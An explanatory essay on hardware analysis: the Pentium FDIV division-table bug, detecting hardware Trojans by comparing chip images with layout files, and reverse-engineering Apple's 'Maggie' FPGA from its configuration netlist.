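This explains the 256 in Coe's division. The divisor 3145727 scales to just under 1.5, so the loss is 4. Edelman proved that a failure cannot happen before the ninth digit, by which time the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 eight times. Undoing those multiplications reduces the loss to 4/4⁸, or 1/16,384. The dividend 4195835 was scaled by dividing it by 4,194,304, so the loss in the original units is 4,194,304/16,384, or 256.

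### Why so few divisions fail

Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers would give an error, which Gwennap says agreed with more than a trillion test cases. With five bad cells in 2,048, errors would be far more common if divisions used all the cells equally.

Edelman's proof explains the difference. The remainder can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it. A failure also requires that the remainder reach that lower cell from the very top of the region for −1 or −2, and that the digits the chip cuts off include particular runs of 1s in both stored numbers. This is possible only if the fifth to tenth binary places of the divisor are all 1s, a result that Coe and P. T. P. Tang had proved earlier. Five columns out of 16 contain a bad cell, and one number in 64 has six 1s in those places, so about one random divisor in 200 is at risk. Even with one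 of these divisors, only a tiny share of dividends lead the remainder into a bad cell.

People don't divide random numbers, however. The divisors most at risk are slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or slightly below one of these multiplied or divided by a power of two. Coe estimated that about one in 200,000 divisions by such numbers goes wrong. Rounding can easily produce these divisors, as in Pratt's example of 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999, which should be 0.33333329 but came out as 0.333329.

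Estimates of the practical risk therefore varied widely. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, said once in 24 days. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, but Gwennap objects that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, which is a serious flaw in IBM's estimate. Nicely also thought Intel's estimate was more realistic, though somewhat optimistic.

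### Coe's reconstruction from wrong answers

Coe worked from a list of 23 numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a column in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Andreas Kaiser had compiled the list by testing about 25 billion random numbers with a program he wrote after seeing another test program in an online discussion.

Coe (1994), in the thread *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!*, explained his reasoning. All but two of the numbers fitted the formula

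3 × 2^(K+30) − (1149 + δ) × 2^(K−2J),

where J and K are whole numbers and δ is roughly between 0 and 1. Because J appears only as 2J, the pattern repeats every two binary digits, which suggested that the divider produced two digits per step and so worked in base 4. The division times in Intel's data book agreed. The rarity of the errors suggested that the chip kept its carries separately, since long runs of 1s seldom occur in the same places in two numbers at once. He assumed the digits −2 to 2, as an experienced designer would.

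Coe then wrote a program that imitated such a divider and compared numbers that failed with nearby numbers that did not. The program reproduced all the published errors and predicted the much larger error in 4195835 ÷ 3145727.

His first version allowed for failures in three columns of the table. He then chose six more divisions that he expected to fail, including 62.999999 ÷ 53.9999999 and 54.999999 ÷ 59.9999999, and all six did. He had no Pentium, so he ran these tests on machines in a computer shop. The final version covered five columns.

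Some readers objected that Coe had used the Windows calculator, which had known bugs. He replied that if the calculator were at fault, its software would have to make exactly the mistakes his model predicted for the hardware. This was a stronger answer than repeating the calculation, because he had predicted the size of the errors as well as their existence.

The outputs left several questions about the chip unanswered. Coe's posted program represents the fault as a rule that removes a fixed amount from the remainder when certain digits coincide, which has the same effect on the quotient as an empty table cell. Coe also suspected that Intel had merged the table's 16 columns into six to save space, and Pratt found that the wrong answers were consistent with either six or 16 columns.

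Edelman points out that where two digits are equally safe, either choice leads to the same quotient, so the outputs of a correct divider can't show which one its table contains. Investigators could work out the contents of the five bad columns only because those columns caused errors. Pratt compares the bug to a particle accelerator, with the errors as scattered particles that expose an otherwise invisible structure.

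### Shirriff's reading of the die

Ken Shirriff photographed the silicon of a faulty Pentium and a corrected one and read the division table from each. Intel had stored the table in a programmable logic array (PLA), a grid in which each position may or may not have a transistor. The transistors in a row make it respond to a particular pattern of input digits. A row can ignore some of those digits, so it can supply the value for several cells of the table. One row in the faulty chip covers four cells, and another covers 64. In total, 112 rows cover 2,048 cells. The PLA still has about 4,900 positions for transistors, more than the number of transistors in the entire 6502 processor of 1975.

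Shirriff worked out the logical equation for each row from the positions of the transistors, then used the equations to work out the contents of every cell. This settled the number of columns, which is 16.

Shirriff also found 16 cells, one at the top of each column, that held 0 but should have held 2, where earlier accounts had counted five. His simulations show that the other 11 cause no errors because Intel's table tends to contain the higher digit where two are safe, which keeps the remainder away from the upper edge. With ordinary addition, the remainder would never reach any of the 16 cells, but the separate carries occasionally push it into five of them. By the general rule for such tables, all 16 entries are missing, but correcting those five would have been enough to make this table work.

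Neither number can be read from the silicon alone. In a PLA, a table cell has no transistor of its own, so an omitted entry leaves no visible gap. In the extracted table, a 0 that should be a 2 looks like the hundreds of other 0s beyond the limits. Shirriff could identify the entries as missing only because the mathematics of SRT division determines what belongs there.

The outputs also helped Shirriff check his reading of the silicon. The circuit that adds the two parts of the remainder for the lookup accepts eight digits from each, whereas Coe had inferred seven. When Shirriff simulated an eight-digit addition, the bug disappeared. Real chips have the bug, so either the lowest inputs are inactive or the wiring into the adder is unusual in some other way. Shirriff had not traced that wiring and left the question open.

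### Three accounts of the cause

*Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994) gives Intel's explanation. Engineers generated the table numerically and then used a script to transfer it to the PLA, but an error in the script left out a few entries. In Halfhill's fuller account, the script dropped five of the 1,066 entries and nobody checked the result. Mike Barton of Intel later wrote to the magazine that published it, saying Halfhill's article was the most accurate he had seen on the subject.

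Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, gives a different account in his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. He writes that the Pentium originally used the 486's table and that managers pressed the engineers to save space shortly before release. The engineers shrank the table and had a proof that the change was safe, but the proof was wrong, and the testers relied on it.

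Shirriff rejects this account because the 486 divided one binary digit at a time and had no such table. He also notes that the faulty PLA had eight unused rows, which designers trying to save space could have removed. Colwell worked in Oregon and the Pentium team was in California, so he may have heard the story second-hand.

Shirriff thinks somebody used the wrong bound. The top boundary in the faulty table closely follows the line you get by lowering the 8/3 limit by 1/8, as if the engineers had applied the correction for separate carries to a boundary that did not need it. Pratt had suggested the same mistake in 1995, from the outputs alone. Shirriff suspects that Intel's account is "technically true but misleading", because the script may have been the program that calculated the table.

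In the silicon, all 16 columns are short by one cell, which is strong evidence against a script that lost five entries haphazardly. It is weaker evidence for a mathematical mistake than Shirriff suggests, because a script that copied a correct table but stopped one cell early in each column would leave the same pattern as a boundary calculated one cell too low.

A faulty proof could also have produced the boundary that Shirriff found. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* mentions a claim that someone had wrongly proved the omitted entries would never be used. Colwell's details about the 486 are wrong, but an engineer who believed such a proof would have drawn the boundary exactly there.

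The chip's self-test does not settle the question either. A built-in circuit read the whole table and computed a checksum from it, a short number that changes if the contents do. Shirriff observes that this confirmed only that the table held the values Intel intended. Faulty chips presumably passed, so whoever set the expected checksum took it from a table that already had the gaps, much as a valid proof can rely on a mistaken specification.

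Only design records could establish the cause. The most useful would be the table as it was before the script transferred it. If that version contained the 16 entries, the script removed them. If not, the mistake came earlier, and notes on how the engineers chose the boundary might show whether they had misapplied a rule or trusted a bad proof.

### The fix

Shirriff's reading of the corrected chip shows that Intel removed about a third of the PLA's terms. Reports at the time said instead that Intel had added the five entries. Gwennap, for example, wrote that the correction added a few terms.

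Intel put a 2 in the missing cells and in every unused cell. This was safe because a correct division never reaches the unused cells. It also simplified the circuit, because each step in the old jagged boundary between the 2s and the unused 0s had needed its own row of the PLA. Without that boundary, a few rows could cover large blocks of cells. The corrected table uses 74 rows instead of 112, which is another reason to doubt that the original designers were desperate for space.

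The new equations are completely different from the old ones, so nobody can point to the transistors that fixed the bug. On chips already in use, programmers could avoid the bug by checking the divisor for the dangerous pattern and, if it was there, multiplying both the dividend and divisor by 15/16 before dividing. This moves the divisor to a safe part of the table without changing the quotient.

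Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December 1994, after IBM suspended sales of its Pentium computers, Intel offered everyone a replacement, and it later put the cost at $475 million. The table in the replacement chips no longer has the top boundary, so an analyst who had only a corrected Pentium could not tell from the table where the designers had thought the limit was.

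## Four chips compared with their layout files

The Pentium's division fault was in Intel's design, which the factory reproduced accurately. A buyer may worry instead that the design is sound but the factory made something different. One way to check is to photograph the finished chip and compare it with its layout file, the layer-by-layer drawing of the chip's shapes that the designers send to the factory.

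### Why a buyer may distrust the factory

Most companies that design chips do not own an up-to-date factory. They send their layout files to outside manufacturers that can afford the equipment, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Somebody could alter a file on the way, or a factory employee could alter the file or the masks, the stencils that print its pattern onto silicon.

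A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. It might leak a secret key or stop the chip on command, and nobody can patch it afterwards as they could software. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), Steffen Becker, who works on detecting such changes, says that in an extreme case an attacker might shut down parts of the telephone network at the push of a button.

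Ordinary testing gives limited protection against Trojans. Factory tests look for parts of the circuit that fail to do their job, but a Trojan can leave every part working and add a function that acts only under some rare condition. Simulating the design before manufacture doesn't help, because the Trojan is not in the design.

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that a buyer who distrusts the factory cannot count on having a clean chip to compare with the suspect one, since the clean chip would also have to come from a factory. The buyer does have the layout file to compare it with instead.

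It is unclear how realistic the threat is. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a rogue engineer could make a particular addition without disturbing a tightly scheduled and closely checked production line.

### How the comparison works

Designers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks from a library. A typical cell is a logic gate or a one-bit memory element. The cells sit in rows, and filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy the gaps. The layout file gives the type and position of every cell.

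In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with their layout files in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They removed silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are, and took several thousand overlapping pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout file and cut out a small image of each cell. Small errors in joining the pictures made them harder to line up with the layout file, because the errors stretched the combined image into a slight trapezium.

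The clearest landmarks in the images are vias, the vertical connections between a cell and the wiring above it, which appear as bright dots. Unlike working cells, filler cells have no vias, so the software checks that none appear where the layout file shows a filler cell. Elsewhere, it compares each cell's image with a model image for that cell type, or only the pattern of vias if necessary, and flags any cell that matches poorly.

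For each cell type, the 2023 software used the first example it found on the chip under test as the model image. The comparison therefore shows whether cells with the same label look alike. If every cell of one type were wrong in the same way, they would all match their model, although a chip with that many wrong cells would probably fail its ordinary tests.

### The 2023 test

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips during his doctoral work and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the layout files. This is a fair substitute because the comparison only detects differences between chip and file. For example, to imitate a cell that a factory had added, the altered file could show filler where the chip had a working cell. The people searching for the changes did not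 know what they were or where Moos had made them.

Each file contained ten changes at random positions. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the record that accompanies the images published by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, lists four changes per chip that involved filler cells ("added" in the table) and six that exchanged one working cell for another of the same size ("replaced"). The chips are named after generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller parts.

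| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area compared (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
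| Hours of imaging (approx.) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing (approx.) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. The figure in the university's press release, "more than 1.5 million" cells, is roughly the number on the 28 nm chip alone. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Added cells were easier to find because the software only had to detect vias where there should have been none.

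The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, or about one in 6,600. Dust or debris caused 161 of these false alarms. The 28 nm chip has about seven times as many cells per unit area as the 90 nm chip, and a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of them.

For the four chips, imaging took about 146 hours and computing took about 14. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the chips and checking the flagged cells by eye.

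With only six replaced cells per chip, finding three of six on the 28 nm chip is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The difference between the chips is probably real, though. If all 24 replaced cells had been equally hard to spot, the chance of all three misses falling on the 28 nm chip would have been about 1%.

### Why this is verification

Puschner and colleagues were verifying the chips rather than reverse-engineering them, although both activities can involve cutting into a chip and photographing it, and they share much of their equipment. The layout file served as the specification, although it lists the shapes the chip should have and doesn't describe what the chip should do. For each cell, they checked whether it was the one named in the file.

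In the layout files that Puschner and colleagues published, each cell is just an outline with an anonymous label, so anyone can run the search on them without knowing which label stands for a NAND gate or what the chip does. An analyst with only the photographs would have to extract a netlist and then interpret it.

As with seL4, a mismatch does not show which side is wrong. In all 40 cases in this test, the chip was right and the layout file was wrong. The images would have looked the same if the factory had made the changes, so a buyer who blames the factory is assuming that the layout file is correct.

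### What a match leaves open

Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout is harmless and free of hidden functions. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption and list what it excludes: tampering by an employee of the design company, compromised design software, and a hidden function in a block bought from another company. In each case the Trojan would be in the layout file, the factory would reproduce it, and the chip would match the file.

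The comparison would also miss an honest design mistake. If someone had compared a Pentium with its layout file in 1994, the division table would have matched because the same entries were missing from both.

The images show only the lowest layer of the chip, so the comparison would also miss a changed connection in the wiring above. It would not detect some changes to the chemical make-up of the silicon either, because these can alter how a transistor behaves without visibly altering its shape. Specialised microscopy can reveal some of these chemical changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult to do evenly across a whole chip.

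Finally, the method destroys the chip. A buyer can examine a few chips from a delivery and use the rest. This is reasonable if the factory made them all from the same masks, but the buyer cannot observe the manufacturing. Existing methods that leave a chip intact either need X-rays from a particle accelerator or cannot show enough detail.

### Results since 2023

Puschner and colleagues thought cleaner images and better software would improve detection on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues tested part of that idea in 2026 by analysing the same images with a new method.

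The new software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias. To build a model of a cell type, it lines up to 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, so a flaw in one image has little effect. The 2023 software flagged any cell that fitted its own label poorly, but the new software flags a cell only if another label fits better. A stray bright spot usually makes a cell fit every label slightly worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

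The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first search had missed.

| False alarms for replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65 nm result is poor because the software misclassified bright flaws in those images as vias, and it flagged nearly 1% of the cells. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

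Unlike the first search, the second was not blind. Three of the six authors, including Moos, had worked on the original study, which had published pictures of changed cells. The second search's success shows that the old images contained enough information to find the three missed changes, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on an unfamiliar chip.

Dorschel and colleagues also wanted to know whether the 28 nm chip was harder because of poor images or because its cells look more alike. For every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, they calculated the share of vias that coincided. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells line up, the score is 0.75. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. The models average out most of the noise in individual images, so the higher score is good evidence that the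 cells themselves are more alike and that better microscopes would solve only part of the problem.

All four libraries contained at least one pair of cell types that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in these images. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs had identical patterns of vias, so better via detection could not tell them apart. The detection rate against a real Trojan could therefore be much lower than 37 out of 40, because Moos's changes were at random positions and a well-informed attacker would choose more carefully.

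Designers can avoid most of this risk by leaving the look-alike cells out of their designs. If the layout file contains none of them, any look-alike on the chip will differ visibly from the cell that should be there. Dorschel and colleagues tried this with a small 28 nm processor. Excluding nine cell types increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and reduced its speed by less than 0.05%. These effects are very small, but designers have to exclude the cells before they send the file to the factory.

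These results are less certain to apply to the newest chips. Factories introduced 28 nm technology around 2010. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) found only four public studies of chip reverse-engineering that covered the next type of transistor, and none that covered the type introduced around 2022.

Knechtel and colleagues used a newer technology, 7 nm, but studied how to keep Trojans out rather than how to find them. Four competing teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to rearrange layouts so that an attacker would have no room to add anything. They also had to keep the layouts fast enough and suitable for manufacture. A team of three specialists then tried to add Trojans. The designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could use.

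A careful layout therefore doesn't remove the need to inspect the finished chip. The exercise didn't test how well anyone could do that at 7 nm, because the organisers gave the altered layout files back to the designers, who could look for the additions without a microscope. A buyer of a real 7 nm chip has only the chip to inspect, and Knechtel and colleagues note that physical inspection becomes harder as the technology advances.

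## An iPhone 7 chip read without documentation

The researchers who compared four chips with their layout files could do so without knowing what the chips did. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) had no drawing to compare with, and their whole task was to find out what a circuit did. The circuit runs on a small iPhone 7 chip that Apple's software calls Maggie.

### What the team had

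Maggie is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of general-purpose parts that becomes a particular circuit only when it loads a configuration file. Apple includes Maggie's file in its openly distributed iPhone software, so the team did not have to photograph any silicon. Volunteers had already documented most of the file format. The team added to their work and used it to convert the file into a netlist of 5,046 components. The largest groups were 3,241 lookup tables, which are tiny memories that each replace one or more logic gates, and 1,342 flip-flops, which each store one bit.

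The conversion left 36 connections in the netlist with a missing start or end. The team repaired them by hand later, once it understood the surrounding circuit.

Outsiders had guessed at the chip's purpose since 2016, when a Forbes headline suggested that it could be the key to Apple's AI plans. Klix and colleagues worked out its general purpose before they analysed any gates. They concluded from Apple's patents, the phone's software and leaked drawings of its circuit board that Maggie controls the Taptic Engine, the part that makes the phone vibrate. The home button of an iPhone 7 does not move, so the Taptic Engine produces the feeling of a click.

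Klix and colleagues call this a black-box study because they had no design documents, although they could see every gate. They did not know how Maggie controls the vibration.

### What synthesis had removed

Engineers usually describe a circuit in a language where one line can add two whole numbers. Synthesis turns that line into dozens of components that each handle a single bit. As with other chips, the resulting netlist lacks module names and boundaries. The team also had to recover several other things that matter more for arithmetic.

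The netlist doesn't show which 16 flip-flops together hold one number. Even after an analyst finds the right group, the order of the digits is unknown. Three unlabelled wires that carry two 1s and a 0 could stand for 3, 5 or 6.

Synthesis also often merges a circuit's control path with its data path. The data path stores numbers and calculates with them, while the control path determines which calculation happens when. Designers normally write the control path as state machines, which step through a fixed set of states. These are separate in the source code, but synthesis often merges them with one another too.

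Finally, a synthesis tool saves space and time by combining logic from different modules and by duplicating gates that drive many others. Two identical lines of source code can therefore produce quite different arrangements of gates.

### From gates to words

The team first cleaned up the netlist by removing duplicates and gates that only passed a signal on, and by splitting complicated lookup tables into simpler parts. Many of these parts were multiplexers, which pass on one selected input out of several. The splitting added more gates than the other steps removed, so the netlist grew to 5,496 gates.

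The next step was to group single digits into words, which are sets of digits that make up one number. Adders were the best starting points because this type of FPGA has special gates for carrying a digit, and an adder links them in a chain from the lowest digit to the highest. The chain shows which gates belong together and the order of their digits. The team used an automatic solver to confirm that each candidate computed an operation such as a sum and did not just look like an adder.

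Once the team knew the order of digits in the adders and memory blocks, it could follow the wires to neighbouring registers and multiplexers and apply the same order there. This worked for 605 of 843 groups of connections. Other software grouped flip-flops into registers based on shared control signals and neighbours.

| Structure | How the team found it | Gates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Automatically | 692 | 13% |
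| Registers | Automatically | 1,342 | 24% |
| Multiplexers | Automatically | 1,217 | 22% |
| Other parts of the data path | By hand | 688 | 13% |
| Control logic | By hand | 631 | 11% |
| Not assigned | | 926 | 17% |

The team thus assigned 4,570 of the 5,496 gates, or 83%, to some structure. For 631 of those gates, the assignment means only that they belong somewhere in the control logic, and the team had no correct answer to check any of the groups against. The 83% therefore does not measure how much of the chip the team understood.

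### The control logic and the recordings

A state machine's next state depends on its current one, so its gates form a loop. Several published methods find state machines by searching for small, separate groups of gates connected in loops. In Maggie, a single group connected in loops contained more than 5,000 gates, nearly the whole circuit. Klix and colleagues tried to separate the state machines by hand but often could not.

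They watched the control logic at work instead. They placed an adapter between Maggie and the phone's circuit board, recorded the signals going in and out while the phone was running, and fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation gave them the value on every wire at every moment.

This made the problem much smaller, because the team only had to work out what the control logic did during the recordings, not everything it could do. It also meant that the team never obtained a full description of the control logic, and Klix and colleagues list separating control logic as a problem they did not solve.

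### From equations to a motion controller

The simulation showed that four units did almost all of Maggie's arithmetic. Each multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each also repeats a fixed sequence of operations, and the control logic chooses where the numbers come from at every step.

The team traced each number to its source, which might be a sensor, a memory block, a register or another of the four units. It wrote down these sources as symbols instead of recording the values, which gave a set of equations. The team used the equations to write a Python program that performed the same calculations as the chip.

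None of the reverse engineers knew enough about signal processing to interpret the program, so they gave it to someone who did. The expert did not need to know anything about netlists. Several parts of the program were biquad filters, a standard component that engineers use to strengthen or weaken particular frequencies. In its usual form, a biquad computes

yₙ = b₀xₙ + b₁xₙ₋₁ + b₂xₙ₋₂ − a₁yₙ₋₁ − a₂yₙ₋₂,

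where x is the input, y is the output, and the subscripts count samples in time. Each output combines the latest three inputs with the previous two outputs. A specialist can recognise this pattern whatever the variables are called.

The expert interpreted Maggie as a closed-loop motion controller, which measures a movement and keeps correcting it. The chip combines two feedback signals from the vibrating part and adjusts them for calibration. It then estimates the part's position and velocity, compares them with a stored description of the desired movement, and changes the driving signal to reduce the difference.

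Klix and colleagues are less certain about the finer details. They write that they "believe" the calibration step converts sensor readings into a position, and that the estimator "appears" to be of a particular textbook type. Knowledge from outside the netlist also supports the labels. From the equations alone, they could probably have inferred a controller for something that vibrates, but they needed the patents and board drawings to connect it to a button that seems to click.

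### Months for Maggie, days for a later design

Analysing Maggie's netlist took months, mainly because suitable software did not exist and the team had to write it. Following numbers through the simulation by hand took many weeks of that time.

The team then turned its methods into general tools and used them to repeat the step from words to equations on Maggie in days instead of weeks. It also analysed a different design from start to finish in a few days.

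The two totals are not directly comparable, because the later design had 1,044 gates, about a fifth as many as Maggie, and the tools were ready before the work began. The result on Maggie is better evidence of a real saving, although by then the team knew the chip well.

The tools also do better on some circuits than others. Klix and colleagues tried them on versions of six published designs for two makes of FPGA. The share of logic gates that the software could confirm as arithmetic ranged from 1% in a processor to 91% in a signal-processing circuit. For Maggie, it was 16%. *REVERSIM* (2023), which introduces a game for studying human analysts, notes that automated methods across the field often work best on netlists that researchers have produced themselves from well-understood designs.

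### How the team checked itself

Each stage depended on the one before, so an early mistake could spoil all the later stages. Klix and colleagues describe some of the work as "groping in the dark" and say they could not always trace an error to its source.

Their main check was to simulate the netlist with the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with those of the real chip. Later they did the same with the Python program. Agreement supports the netlist in the first comparison and the equations in the second, because a badly ordered register or a misread multiplexer would very likely have produced some wrong outputs.

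The later design was a stricter test because its correct answer was known independently. It was a Hilbert transformer, a circuit that shifts every frequency in a signal by a quarter of a cycle. The team synthesised the published source code into a netlist and tried to recover the design from the netlist alone, using test inputs supplied with the code instead of recordings from a phone.

The software identified all 17 carry chains as ten subtractions and seven additions and put the digits of every group in the correct order. It assigned more than 90% of the gates without help. The team then gave the resulting program to a signal-processing expert who did not know what the design was. The expert correctly identified a Hilbert transformer and drew a diagram that largely matched the official one. Some differences were in layout, and others came from implementation details, such as where the designer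 had placed a delay.

Klix and colleagues argue that this success supports their account of Maggie. It does support their account of the arithmetic, where both studies used similar steps, but it is much weaker evidence about the control logic. In the Hilbert transformer, the team found all the relevant control signals by looking at which wires led to the control inputs of registers, whereas every attempt to separate Maggie's control logic had failed.

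### Why matching recordings cannot prove equivalence

Two circuits are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. A recording covers only some sequences, for a limited time, so it can't prove that two circuits are equivalent. The mathematician Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any experiment on a closed machine with a finite number of states, another machine exists that would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment.

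For example, suppose a circuit counts from 0 to 7 repeatedly, advancing once per clock tick, and an observer records it from tick 0 to tick 19. A second circuit counts the same way but stops permanently at tick 19.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | … | 7 | 8 | … | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counter | 0 | 1 | … | 7 | 0 | … | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter that stops | 0 | 1 | … | 7 | 0 | … | 3 | 3 | 3 |

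The two recordings are identical, and nothing in them indicates what happens on tick 20. A longer recording would reveal this counter, but not one that stops after the recording ends.

Such a circuit can be small. The ordinary counter needs three flip-flops to store its eight states. The counter that stops needs five to store its 20 states, one for each recorded tick. Each additional flip-flop doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with 20 flip-flops could match the ordinary counter for a million ticks before stopping.

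Moore also showed that if two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 steps will reveal the difference. The two counters have at most 20 states each, so 39 steps are enough. Maggie's 1,342 flip-flops could in principle hold 2^1342 different patterns, or about 10^404, so this bound is too large to be useful in practice.

Klix and colleagues could see inside their machine, unlike the one in Moore's argument, which nobody can open. An analyst who found the extra flip-flops in the second counter could work out what they did without waiting for tick 20. So the netlist contains evidence about Maggie's behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

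Moore's argument applies more strongly to the Python program because the team derived the program from recorded runs. For example, if Maggie has a mode for a damaged sensor and no sensor failed during the recordings, the netlist includes the gates for that mode but the program lacks its equations. The program would still match every recorded output. The team has good evidence that its account describes Maggie's normal operation, but no proof that the account is complete.

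### What a proof of equivalence would add

Software can sometimes prove that two descriptions of a circuit are equivalent, much like the seL4 proofs. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system that combines such proofs with language models. The system rewrites a netlist as readable code and keeps a result only if a separate program proves that the code and the netlist always give the same outputs after a reset.

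The netlist serves as the specification, so any mistake in it would carry over into a design proved to match it. A proof also doesn't show that anyone has understood the circuit, because, as Efe and colleagues point out, a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist passes too. They therefore counted a result as a success only if it also removed more than 60% of the basic logic operations, for instance by replacing many gates with "counter + 1".

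They tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit. Their system succeeded at least once on 17 of them, compared with six when they just gave the model the whole netlist. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, close to Maggie's size, but it succeeded in only one of four attempts. An earlier version once recovered part of a processor with 20,794 gates.

Efe and colleagues also tested whether the models were working from the netlist or reproducing published code. Given the whole netlist of a public communications circuit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered readable code in four of five attempts. When the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour in four places, the same model returned near-copies of the gates all five times. It had probably recognised the original circuit in the first test. The researchers' own system, which used a smaller model, recovered the altered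 circuit in all three attempts, so its success there did not depend on having seen that exact design.

An equivalence proof of this kind for Maggie would rule out a hidden mode missing from the readable code. It would not replace the signal-processing expert, because code that adds one to a counter can be correct for every input without showing what the counter counts.

### Where the field stands

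Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse-engineering, 77 of which are mainly about analysing netlists. They divide that analysis into the steps the Maggie team followed: grouping gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm, and making sense of it.

Most research deals with the first two steps. Few papers try to combine control and data into an algorithm, and the survey describes the last step as largely unexplored. The only approach it reports for that step is manual analysis by subject experts, and its only example is Maggie. Klix is one of the survey's lead authors, so this is partly an assessment of his own work, and it admits how much of that study depended on a person recognising a filter.

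Karadağ and colleagues also criticise the conditions under which researchers test their methods. Almost all the methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist comes from photographs of a chip. Some assume that the state machines are easy to separate, and the survey uses Maggie as a counterexample.

The survey then tried to reproduce published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers offered software or data to the public, in 30 separate packages, and only 18 had working tools, available material and results that someone could check. The survey reproduced the key results of seven papers, or 4% of the total. Among the 18, the main reason for failure was missing data or missing evaluation software. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of this research, but the 4% figure doesn't mean that most of it is wrong.

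Klix and colleagues published their analysis tools but agreed with Apple and the chip's manufacturer not to release Maggie's netlist. Another team can test the tools on other circuits, but it would have to recover the netlist again to check what they reported about Maggie.

### How human analysts work

Because so much depends on people, a few researchers have studied how analysts solve reverse-engineering problems. In the earliest laboratory work, Louis Lee and Philip Johnson-Laird (2013) used very small systems in which switches controlled an electric light. In *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation*, Wiesen, Albartus and colleagues (2019) cite its findings that people divide a system into smaller systems and that how its components depend on one another affects how people solve it.

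In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 41 people solving circuit puzzles and asked them to explain their thinking, either during the task or afterwards. Eye tracking could show which gate a person was looking at, and the spoken explanations helped to show why. The study mainly tested whether these methods work. Its puzzles had three switches, and so only eight possible settings, which makes them much simpler than a netlist of 5,000 gates.

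Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, used a more realistic task. One professional and eight students who had done well in a 14-week course each received a netlist of 4,653 components. They had to find and remove its watermark, a hidden mark that lets a designer prove that someone has copied a circuit.

All nine succeeded and went through the same three phases. They looked for components that might belong to the watermark, checked which ones did, and then changed the circuit. The students spent on average 12% of their time on the search, 58% on checking and 30% on the change. They alternated between writing short programs to search the netlist and inspecting components by eye, and did most of their inspecting in the first two phases.

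The professional took 162 minutes, the fastest student 169 and the slowest student 398. Programming skill does not seem to explain the gap between the two students, because only 47% of the fastest student's programs were free of syntax errors, compared with 73% of the slowest student's. The fastest student split the problem into parts and planned the final step while still working on the second. Both students had the same trouble reading data from the components, which held one up for about 10 minutes and the other for about 70.

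The fastest student also had the highest score for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Students with higher scores tended to finish sooner, but only seven took the test and one clearly did not fit the pattern, so Becker and colleagues treat the link as an idea for further research.

The watermark netlist was almost as large as Maggie's, but every participant finished in less than seven hours of work. They had an error-free netlist, ready-made tools and a paper explaining how the watermark worked, and only 54 of the 4,653 components mattered to the task. Klix and colleagues had to account for the whole calculation without knowing in advance which gates they could ignore.

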